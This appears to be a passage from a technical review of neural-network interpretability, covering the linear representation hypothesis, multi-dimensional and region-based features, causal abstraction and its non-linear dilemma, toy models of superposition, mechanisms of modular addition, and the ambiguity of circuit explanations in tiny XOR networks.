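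One can accept that conclusion for a linear network, because it treats all its inputs alike. But the centroid is also constant inside each region of a ReLU network, so it doesn't move when a property grows stronger and changes the output without switching any neuron. In networks where each image has its own region, a visible change to an image will almost always switch some neurons, so two images should rarely have exactly the same centroid. How far the centroid moves depends on the weights of the neurons that switched, and need not be proportional to the change in the output.

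## Mathematics of activation directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks encode features as directions among their activations, but the hypothesis doesn't specify what it means to encode a feature as a direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in use. A concept such as gender might be a line along which the vectors of paired words differ, like those for "king" and "queen". It might also be anything that a linear probe can measure, or anything that a researcher can change by adding a vector without changing other concepts. They defined the idea formally and proved that the three meanings are connected at the last step of a language model.

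### Reading and writing a concept

The model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x), and it has a fixed word vector γ(y) for every word y that it could output next. In the last step, it scores each word y by the dot product λ(x)·γ(y), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Park and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the context causes and that in turn causes the output. For example, a text about a queen makes the next word more likely to be a female one. For simplicity, they consider concepts with two values and assume that the value can be read from the output word, so "king" always means male. Each concept then comes with pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if their values can be combined freely. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable,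 because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French and the choice between English and Russian are not, because no word is both French and Russian.

The reading direction of a concept is the direction in which all its word pairs differ. For gender, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) must both be positive multiples of it. Dividing one softmax probability by another shows why this direction reads the concept, since everything cancels except the two scores:

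log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The inner product of the context vector with the direction is therefore the log odds of the female word, up to a positive factor that depends on the word pair.

The writing direction is the vector to add to the context vector to change the concept. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of contexts that give the concept different probabilities but give every separable concept the same probability. The differences between the paired context vectors must share one direction. Park and colleagues prove that adding this direction raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" and leaves the probability of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the definition as these two conditions on the output.

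A feature's reading and writing directions are usually different. Suppose a model with two-dimensional vectors has the four words below. The reading directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French. The writing direction for gender must have a positive dot product with (1, 0) and a dot product of zero with (1, 1), so it is (1, −1).

| Word | Word vector | Score change after adding (1, 0) to the context | Score change after adding (1, −1) |
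|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

Adding the reading direction makes the output more female but also more French, while adding the writing direction raises both female words equally and does nothing else.

### The inner product that links them

The reading directions for gender and French, (1, 0) and (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but this value depends on the choice of coordinates and is not evidence that the model treats the two as related. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the transposed inverse of A, no score changes. In the example, one such matrix moves "queen", "roi" and "reine" to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the cosine becomes 0. The training loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it is the same for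 both versions.

Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that is zero for every pair of causally separable concepts, and call it a causal inner product. It has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix. In the example, M can have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the reading direction for gender, (1, 0), by M gives its writing direction, (1, −1), and multiplying the reading direction for French, (1, 1), by M gives its writing direction, (0, 1). They prove that M converts reading directions into writing directions in general, as long as there are enough separable concepts to span the space. This unifies the three meanings, because a researcher who has found a concept's direction from word pairs can compute both a probe and a steering vector from it.

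In a real model, nobody can list enough concepts to find M directly. Park and colleagues estimate it as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept gives no information about the value of a separable concept. In the four-word example, the estimate is exactly 4M, and the factor of 4 does not affect directions. Even under this assumption, orthogonality leaves one number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all these numbers to 1, and admit that they have no principle for choosing them.

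A post on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is plausible because random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude. Near-zero inner products between concepts are therefore weak evidence that the inner product has captured their meaning. The objection does not affect the theorems, which are conditional on the directions existing.

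### Where the output enters

Both of Park and colleagues' directions depend on what the model outputs. The reading direction comes from the words the model can choose between, and the writing direction from changes in their probabilities. A property that never affects the probability of any word has neither direction. In the two-neuron network from the first section, x₁ has no effect on the output near the input (3, 1), so it would not be a concept there.

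Researchers often look for activation directions without using the model's output. They train linear probes on activations and labels, and sparse autoencoders on activations alone. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on signs of maleness, which the reading direction would leave out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly as an assumption, to justify probes, autoencoders and steering. Such work does not automatically meet the output condition in the formal version.

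The formal version also covers less than the practice it might justify. Its theorems apply to the context vector at the end of the model, where only a softmax remains. A vector added in a middle layer passes through further nonlinear layers, so it may not change one concept cleanly. The theorems also assume that the output word reveals the concept, which is restrictive. When a model adds two numbers, whether it carries a 1 affects the answer, but a single digit of the answer does not reveal whether it did.

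For middle layers, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that the hypothesis usually combines. The first is that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions multiplied by their strengths. The second is that a linear function can recover each strength from that vector. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. If only one is present, at strength 1, projecting the vector onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the negative values. If two are present at strength 1, the projection onto each of their directions is only ½. If all three are present at strength 1, the vector is zero, as though none were present. The first claim holds in every case, but the second holds only when few features are present at once. The paper shows that nonlinear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding.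 It also shows that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if both claims must hold.

### Features with several dimensions

The discussion so far gives no reason why a feature should need only one number. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of one or more numbers to each input in some subset of the inputs, and calls the feature active on that subset. For example, the value of an integer is a one-dimensional feature that is active on integers. Each active feature adds a vector to the activation vector. This added vector lies in the feature's own line, plane or larger subspace, and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular.

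This combines the region view with the direction view. The subset is an input region, and the network treats its members alike by representing them all in one subspace. Their positions within the subspace show how they differ. A group of polytopes cannot express such differences, and a direction alone does not specify the inputs for which it has meaning.

But this definition would count any two unrelated features, taken together, as a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore count a multi-dimensional feature as genuine only if it is irreducible. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two statistically independent groups, like the latitude and longitude of places. It is also reducible if it is a mixture of cases that do not overlap, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate axis for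 each breed.

The days of the week can form an irreducible feature because they lie on a circle in calendar order. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The coordinates are not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0, and rotating the circle does not make them independent. Dropping one coordinate would also lose information, because Thursday and Friday have the same first coordinate.

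The mixture condition is harder to apply because, taken literally, it makes seven isolated points reducible. A line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the cases, and those cases need only one dimension. Only a feature that spreads continuously around the circle would be irreducible. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure how nearly each condition is met. For the weekday points they found in GPT-2, they report that the coordinates share at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation, where 0 would mean independence. Some narrow band across the plane contains 47.5% of the points, compared with about 29% for seven perfect, equally frequent points. Most other groups of latents looked more reducible on both measures.

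Engels and colleagues found this circle of weekdays with sparse autoencoders, although each autoencoder latent is one-dimensional. Two latents could span the plane of the circle, but both would usually have to be active at once, which training penalises. A larger dictionary will instead learn many directions around the circle, perhaps one per day. A list of its latents would then show seven separate features without the order of the days. Engels and colleagues recover the order by linking latents whose directions are similar. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and more distant ones a negative value, but linking neighbours is enough to put all seven days in one group. In GPT-2 the method found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups by how irreducible each was, and these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively.

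A circle suits calendar arithmetic, because adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and when the researchers changed the position on the circle inside these two models, the answers changed accordingly. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly. The circle is still a feature of GPT-2 under their definition, because the definition is purely statistical, as they acknowledge, and does not require the model to use the feature.

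### Regions of activation space

A circle of weekday activations could represent a continuous scale, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday, or only seven separate days. Engels and colleagues favoured the continuous reading because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far as clock times did.

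Uncertainty about the day does not produce activations in the gaps between days either. When a sentence gave two possible days for a flight ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation stayed near the direction of one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

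Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly later layers respond to small changes at each point around the circle. They computed the Jacobian from the second layer to the twenty-eighth and took the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result was lowest at the seven days and higher between them, and the low areas extended inwards and outwards like spokes. Each spoke is a region of activation space in which small movements have little effect. Directions describe how the seven regions are arranged but would miss the boundaries between them.

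Gupta and colleagues note limits to the evidence for separate regions. Researchers do not yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the places that real inputs occupy. The output scores of the weekday names account for much, but not all, of the sevenfold pattern. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour might behave differently.

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) defines a concept as a region of activation space. The older method, concept activation vectors, fits a hyperplane between the activations of examples with and without the concept, and takes the direction perpendicular to it. Crabbé and van der Schaar allow the examples of a concept to form several clusters, and judge a new activation by how close it lies to examples of each kind. This can separate sets that no hyperplane can, such as those in the previous section's counterexample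 to the lemma on linear separation, where one set of inputs had the activations (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the other had (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the closeness of two points at distance d is e^(−d²), and each activation's score is its total closeness to the first set minus its total closeness to the second. Members of the first set score 0.40 and members of the second score −0.40.

Distances depend on the coordinates, so at a model's last step the same freedom that made the cosine arbitrary also affects regions drawn by distance. Only rotations and shifts are harmless, since they preserve distances. More importantly, the region comes from examples a researcher has labelled. Someone could draw a region around the activations of any set of pictures, even a random one, and the definition doesn't require later layers to respond to it. Gupta and colleagues' spokes come from the network's own responses,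 but they have no meaning until someone finds out which inputs fall in them.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Some directions, planes and regions have clear meanings, but that doesn't show how much of a network they explain. The strong feature hypothesis is that everything a network computes breaks down into directions, each with a simple meaning. The weak version, which has good evidence, is only that networks encode some properties as directions. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to make a model safe by listing its features and checking that none is dangerous. If only the weak version is true, finding a direction for deception would be informative, but failing to find one would not show that the model never deceives.

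It is unclear what "simple" means. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and there may be no natural list of concepts for the directions to match. A direction may also have a clear role but no meaning in terms of inputs. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, and a network might keep one too. A researcher who collected the inputs that activate the counter would see no pattern in them, because the counter makes sense only as part of the procedure.

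A deeper objection is that a system can have knowledge that isn't stored in any variable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. Suppose a chess program prefers one move to another because the first did better in a search of many continuations. The program stores its final preference in a variable, but no variable contains the reasons, which are spread over the whole search. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because if applying every explicit rule required another explicit rule, the process would never end. Similarly, a direction that is active on Arabic text shows where a network stores its conclusion, but not whether the network recognised the alphabet or the grammar.

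Defenders of directions reply that the hypothesis concerns what a network stores between its steps, and the steps themselves can be arbitrarily nonlinear. They can also expect directions wherever a network makes a decision, since a neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold and the weights of that sum are a direction. If many later steps use the same properties in different combinations, giving each property its own direction keeps them apart. The chess program is also an extreme case, because few researchers expect to find a literal search tree inside a language model. These replies make it plausible that directions are common, but they do not show that nothing else matters.

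One can also defend the hypothesis by weakening it. If features need not have simple meanings, a network might work entirely with directions that people cannot interpret, and current experiments could hardly distinguish it from one that works in some other way. The weekday circle would be a counterexample if features had to be one-dimensional, but Engels and colleagues' definition allows planes. Their change is well motivated, but if researchers widen the definition for every counterexample, no observation could refute the hypothesis.

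### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also propose an algorithm and test whether the network behaves as though it were running that algorithm, without choosing a type of feature in advance. The formal version of this test is called causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) builds on a definition by Beckers and Halpern, in which an algorithm is a graph of variables and an abstraction maps the network's states to the values of those variables. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as the corresponding change in the network.

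In the original version, each variable has its own group of neurons. This is too strict if networks spread variables over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues pass each layer's activations through an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites them in new coordinates, and assign those coordinates to variables. To test a variable, they replace its coordinates with those from another input, reverse the map and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

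The network computes colour r and shape c, then answers whether the object is a red cube. If it follows the algorithm "compute colour, compute shape, answer yes if red and cube", then replacing the value of r for a blue cube with its value for a red egg should make the answer yes. This swap changes (r, c) from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), and the network does answer yes.

Geiger and colleagues searched only among rotations and reflections of activation space, so each variable had to occupy its own direction or subspace. The definition does not require this, but Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction the test is trivial, because some alignment map makes the algorithm match the network perfectly, whatever the algorithm's internal variables are. Their theorem assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that at every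 layer some activation leads to each possible output. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the layers, and that the network and the algorithm both solve the task.

A small network shows how this can happen. Suppose its hidden layer has the activations (0.1, 0) for blue eggs, (0.2, 0) for blue cubes, (0.3, 0) for red eggs and (0.9, 0) for red cubes, and it answers yes if the first number exceeds 0.5. These activations only label the four cases, but a reversible map can send them to (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The first coordinate then represents colour and the second shape, and swapping either one between objects always gives the right answer. Another map can do the same for an algorithm that replaces shape with a variable that is true for blue eggs and red cubes, and answers yes if that variable is true and the object is red. Both algorithms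 pass the swap test perfectly because the maps already contain the variables, and the network only has to give the four cases different activations.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether computers can find such maps in practice. Their most realistic task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the two names appear. With a small reversible neural network as the map, the algorithm matched language models from the Pythia family almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and so could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, since it assumes a network that solves the task. A simpler task asks whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. On this task, nonlinear maps exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network.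 But accuracy stayed at about 50% under every map for an algorithm that copies its first input. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to maps that were too small.

### What a restriction to linear maps has to do

A restriction on the map must prevent it from supplying the computation that the researcher wants to find in the network. Requiring the map to be linear does this in the small examples. If we allow only rotations and reflections of the activations (0.1, 0) to (0.9, 0), swapping a coordinate between a blue cube and a red egg gives a first number that is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.3. The network then outputs no where the algorithm outputs yes, so the colour-and-shape algorithm fails. In the network with separate coordinates for r and c, the same algorithm passes without any rotation, while the algorithm with the odd pair fails under every rotation. The restricted test therefore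 distinguishes between the networks and between the algorithms. It permits planes as well as lines, so the weekday circle can still be a variable.

The assumption that variables are encoded linearly is only partly justified. Each neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of activations, so a single neuron can pick out a variable that has its own direction. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for the output words. But a whole layer can use information that no single neuron can extract. If a later layer uses a variable that is encoded nonlinearly, a linear test will miss it. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between a test that may miss such variables and one that accepts nearly anything.

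*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem about models with identical output probabilities. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all such models or in none. Linear properties then depend on a model's behaviour rather than on the particular weights that training found. This is a reason to study them, but it does not show that any given concept has one.

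*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Alignment maps can be ordered similarly, by which transformations are allowed. If none are allowed, single neurons matter. If rotations are allowed, directions and the angles between them matter. If any invertible linear map is allowed, directions still matter but angles don't. If every reversible function is allowed, any two layers that keep all their inputs distinct count as the same, and there is nothing left to discover about how either encodes them. Choosing which transformations to allow therefore means deciding in advance which differences between networks count.

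Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear. Passing a linear test is not enough by itself to establish this. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters was trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability, while the most powerful nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate from the start. This pattern favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

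The nonlinear map failed when the sentences used to test it had different names from those used to train it. A map that only memorises how to produce the right outputs should fail this way, so testing on new kinds of input can identify some of the memorising maps that the theorem permits, without assuming linearity. Linear maps need such tests too, because some scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that even a rotation can contribute part of the answer.

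## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a large model, so it is hard to tell whether a definition picks out the right ones. Researchers get around this by training small networks on tasks they design themselves. They know which properties of the input the task requires, so they can check whether a method finds irrelevant properties or misses required ones. But the task only determines what a successful network must compute, and a particular network may compute it in any of several ways.

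### Colour that may or may not matter

Walker and colleagues tested their distinction between extracted and used properties on FashionMNIST, a standard dataset of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. They gave each picture one of ten colours and trained networks to name the type of clothing. They varied how strongly colour correlated with class, from not at all to perfectly. Random colours do not help with the task, but if every class has its own colour, a network can get every answer right from colour alone.

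They then trained linear probes to predict the colour from either the network's activations or its centroids (the sums of the rows of the Jacobian). The probes could predict the colour from the activations at every level, even when the colour was random, but from the centroids only to the extent that the colour was related to the class.

The result for activations is convincing. When the colours are random, the probe cannot infer the colour from the type of clothing, so it can succeed only if the activations encode the colour itself. The network has extracted a property that its task does not need, and a definition by direction would count that property as a feature.

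The result for centroids is harder to interpret, because a probe can also predict the colour from the class. Suppose a network ignores colour, its centroids encode only the type of clothing, and colour matches the class in a share p of the pictures and is random in the rest. A probe that always predicts the usual colour of the class will be right in p + (1 − p)/10 of cases, which is 10% when p is 0, 55% when p is ½ and 100% when p is 1. Its accuracy would rise steadily with the correlation even though the network never used colour.

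A network probably does use colour when colour predicts the class perfectly, because colour is easier to detect than shape, but the probes do not measure this. A direct test, which Walker and colleagues do not report, would be to recolour the same picture after training and see whether the network's answer changes. It would also help to train and test the probes on randomly coloured pictures, whatever colours the network was trained on, so that the probes could not infer colour from class. If centroids then revealed colour only in networks whose answers changed with it, they would be tracking whether a network uses colour. Networks trained with intermediate correlations between colour and class would be the most informative, because they can rely on colour, shape or both.

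### A star in the plane

Walker and colleagues also trained a ReLU network to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside or outside a star. The network has only two inputs and one output, so they could draw the boundary of every neuron and compare it with the star.

The boundaries of the neurons in the second hidden layer lay along the star's outer edges and together marked off three sectors outside it. The boundaries of the third layer traced the edges of the star itself and completed the separation of inside from outside. To check this, Walker and colleagues altered neurons in the third layer and measured how far the network's centroids moved. The changes affected the centroids along the whole outline of the star.

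They also followed the centroids of points on the star's edges during training. At first, the centroids were arranged much like the points, because the weights were random. The centroids then gradually moved into straight lines, one for each edge, and these lines were visible before the centroids reached their final positions. The same pattern appeared for a bowtie, a Reuleaux polygon (a shape with curved sides) and a network with smooth nonlinear functions.

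Walker and colleagues predicted this result, but almost any accurate classifier would produce it. With a single output, the centroid is the gradient of that output, the direction in which the output changes fastest. Near a straight edge, a good classifier's output depends mainly on the distance from the edge, so its gradient is perpendicular to the edge. Every point along the edge therefore has a centroid in roughly the same direction, even in two networks that solve the task in very different ways.

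It can also be unclear what the known features are, as in this experiment. Walker and colleagues state that the network should acquire the inside and the outside of the star as features, but elsewhere they treat each edge as a feature. The choice matters under their hypothesis, because a point just inside an edge and a point just outside it have centroids in the same direction, since the output changes in the same direction on both sides. The direction of the centroid therefore identifies the edge but not the side, although the task is to determine the side.

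On a curved side, the perpendicular turns from one end to the other. In a Reuleaux triangle, it turns by 60° along each side. A ReLU network approximates such a side with straight pieces, so the number of centroid lines would depend on how many pieces the network uses.

The sectors outside the star are better evidence because the training labels did not mark them. Walker and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation and computed centroids for the second layer alone. These centroids clustered by the sector their points came from. A researcher could have discovered this intermediate grouping without knowing about it in advance. However, the evidence is only visual and comes from t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

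### Features supplied by the researcher

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves. Each input is a list of numbers, each defined as the strength of one feature. A feature is absent (strength 0) in a chosen share of the inputs and has a random strength between 0 and 1 in the rest. The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W, which compresses it into fewer dimensions, and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of constants. Some features count more than others in the training loss.

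With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were absent. When all five were always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and discarded the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon.

Rarity matters because overlapping directions interfere when several features are present, as three directions 120° apart do. If the five directions of the pentagon have a length of about 1.2 and the constants are all −0.45, the network rebuilds a single feature of strength 1 correctly. When two neighbouring features of strength 1 are present together, it rebuilds each at about 1.45.

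Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each input, a task that requires computation in the hidden neurons. Two neurons are enough for one input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the inputs were rarely zero, each neuron responded to a single input, but when they were mostly zero, many neurons responded to several. This is the paper's best evidence on polysemantic neurons, because it shows that neurons can respond to unrelated inputs even when the features are well defined.

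The experiments are much less useful for deciding what a feature is. The network first multiplies the input by W, so each feature automatically has a direction, its column of W. Training determines only which columns are zero and how the others are arranged. The linear representation hypothesis is therefore true of these networks by construction. The loss also compares the outputs with the inputs one entry at a time, which settles in advance that "feature 1" is a feature and "feature 1 plus feature 2" is not. Elhage and colleagues looked for a better definition because of the same question about "cat" and "cat plus car".

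Experiments on the network that rebuilds its input cannot separate the directional and functional definitions either. The network must reproduce every entry, so any feature it stores also affects the output. To separate the two definitions, a researcher would have to supply some features that the task does not need, as with the random colours. But because the features in these networks are known, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on the two hidden numbers and check whether its latents match the columns of W, which is impossible in a language model.

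### Three accounts of modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The rule is completely known and a small transformer can learn it perfectly, yet researchers have given three accounts of what the transformer's MLP layer does.

According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), Nanda and colleagues gave the first account of how a network does modular addition in 2023. They found that the network represents each number as a point on a circle. With p possible numbers, the number a has an angle of ka, where k is a whole multiple of 2π/p, called a frequency. The network uses a handful of frequencies. On a twelve-hour clock with the lowest frequency, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle of 2.

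The network stores the cosines and sines of the angles and must combine them to get the angle of the sum. One way is to multiply:

cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

The last step scores each possible answer c by adding up terms proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), one for each frequency k. The correct answer gets the highest score because its cosine is 1 at every frequency. Nanda and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every possible pair of numbers and found that multiplication explained its outputs well. But a ReLU layer only adds, scales and sets negative values to zero, and they did not explain how it multiplies.

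One of the researchers on that paper later proposed an explanation based on squares. Any product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For example, 3 × 2 = 25/4 − 1/4. A sum of a few ReLUs can approximate a square with straight segments, so the layer could approximate both squares and subtract. The idea came from work on other small networks. This explanation filled the gap in the first account, but the evidence for it was weak because any way of approximating a product would fit the same table of outputs.

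The third account came from Zhong and colleagues, who had studied a slightly different network, a transformer whose attention is constant, so that the layer before the MLP averages the points for a and b. The average of two points on a circle lies on the line through the centre that runs midway between them. Here it is the point (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)) multiplied by cos(k(a − b)/2). The MLP therefore has to double the angle k(a + b)/2 instead of multiplying two numbers. Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza" algorithm, and the earlier network's the "clock". They also checked the doubling by trying every input.

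Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons do it. They trained such a network on 59 numbers, with 512 neurons, and found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Neuron i responds to a cosine wave shifted by some angle φᵢ, called its phase. Its effect on the scores is also a cosine wave, and the phase of this second wave is almost exactly 2φᵢ. For each frequency, the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

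∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn, and the right-hand side is the score the network needs. The formula works because cutting off the negative half of a wave leaves a shape that contains a weaker wave of twice the frequency. Multiplying by cos(kc + 2φ) and averaging over all phases picks out this weaker wave and cancels everything else. The network approximates the integral with a sum of rectangles, one for each neuron. If a + b and c are both zero, twelve neurons with equal weights and evenly spaced phases give 0.715 and sixteen give 0.693, compared with the exact value of 0.667.

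The evidence for the integral is stronger than the evidence for the other accounts because it comes from the weights as well as the outputs. The idea that the layer multiplies gives no reason to expect the outgoing phase to be twice the incoming one. Yip and colleagues also used the integral to bound the layer's error from the weights alone, without running the layer on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. They measured errors relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be worthless. Their bounds were 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are informative but loose. Yip and colleagues attribute the looseness to their incomplete understanding of how the network places its rectangles.

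The network's scores seemed to contradict them. The pizza algorithm predicts scores proportional to |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)), and the clock algorithm predicts the same without the first factor. The scores fitted the clock formula better, with an R² (the share of variation that a formula explains) of 0.98 against 0.86. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would have chosen the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues then split each ReLU into two parts, using ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and looked at the contribution of the second part alone. The pizza formula fitted this contribution with an R² of 0.99, and the clock formula with 0.85.

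The difference arises because the network corrects for a weakness in the pizza algorithm. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre and provides little information about the sum, so the pizza algorithm gives all answers nearly the same score. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which favours the correct answer in just those cases. The resulting scores resemble those of the clock algorithm.

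The integral does not fit every network equally well. Of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained from different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In 78 of those 100, the doubled phases fitted closely at all the main frequencies. All 151 had constant attention. These results do not show whether the same integral explains the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where the MLP receives something other than an average.

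Researchers changed their account of the layer partly because they began to require an explanation to be shorter than the computation it describes. A table of the layer's outputs on all inputs is accurate but no shorter, so they had to say what the neurons do.

The cosines and sines remained the features at either end of the layer, but the description of the step between them changed. If features are the variables of the network's program, the account based on squares adds two intermediate variables, while the account based on an integral adds none. A single neuron fires for a regular pattern of sums, so it could easily be mistaken for a detector of those sums, but in the second account it is one of the many rectangles that approximate the integral.

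### Counting the circuits in a tiny network

Modular addition took several rounds of work because the researchers had to guess each algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and count how many passed the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

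They first looked for circuits, which here means subgraphs with a path from inputs to output. They deleted everything outside each circuit, ran what remained as a separate network, and called the circuit perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They found 85 perfect circuits.

Next, they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. To do this, they split each neuron's activation range into a part that stands for 0 and a part that stands for 1. An interpretation is consistent if each gate, applied to the values of its input neurons, gives the right value for its own neuron. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

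They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its variables. They tested each match with interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each. Sutter and colleagues needed very flexible maps to make an arbitrary algorithm fit a network, but here the test failed to single out one answer even though each variable could be matched only to a group of neurons.

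As the width of the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

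The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. Two of them differ only in the output gate, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are the values of the two neurons that feed into it. These gates give different outputs only if P and Q are both 0, and no input to the network makes them both 0. The 24 interpretations form only six groups if we put together those that assign the same values to every neuron on all four inputs.

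Researchers could separate some of the others by intervening. In this example, P is 0 when one input is 1, and Q is 0 when both are. Patching each neuron with its activation from an input where its value is 0 would make both values 0 at once, and the output would show which gate fits better. The consistency test leaves out this case because it covers only states that arise naturally.

The remaining six interpretations differ in where they set the threshold that turns activations into 0s and 1s. The activation of both neurons in the first hidden layer falls as the number of 1s in the input rises from none to one to two. A threshold between none and one makes the neuron a NOR gate, and a threshold between one and two makes it a NAND gate. Both readings are valid, but it is more natural to say that the neuron encodes the number of 1s. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring every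 feature to be either 0 or 1. Defining features by direction would preserve the number and avoid having to choose a threshold.

In this second network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR and found that four matched perfectly. One is "A or B, but not both". Another, "not (both or neither)", uses the same neurons but swaps the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two repeat a step unnecessarily. The more serious ambiguity is about location, because either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can serve as the OR gate.

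Some of the variety also comes from the simplicity of the task. XOR has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so a subgraph has to get very little right to count as perfect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six gates at once, and the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change.

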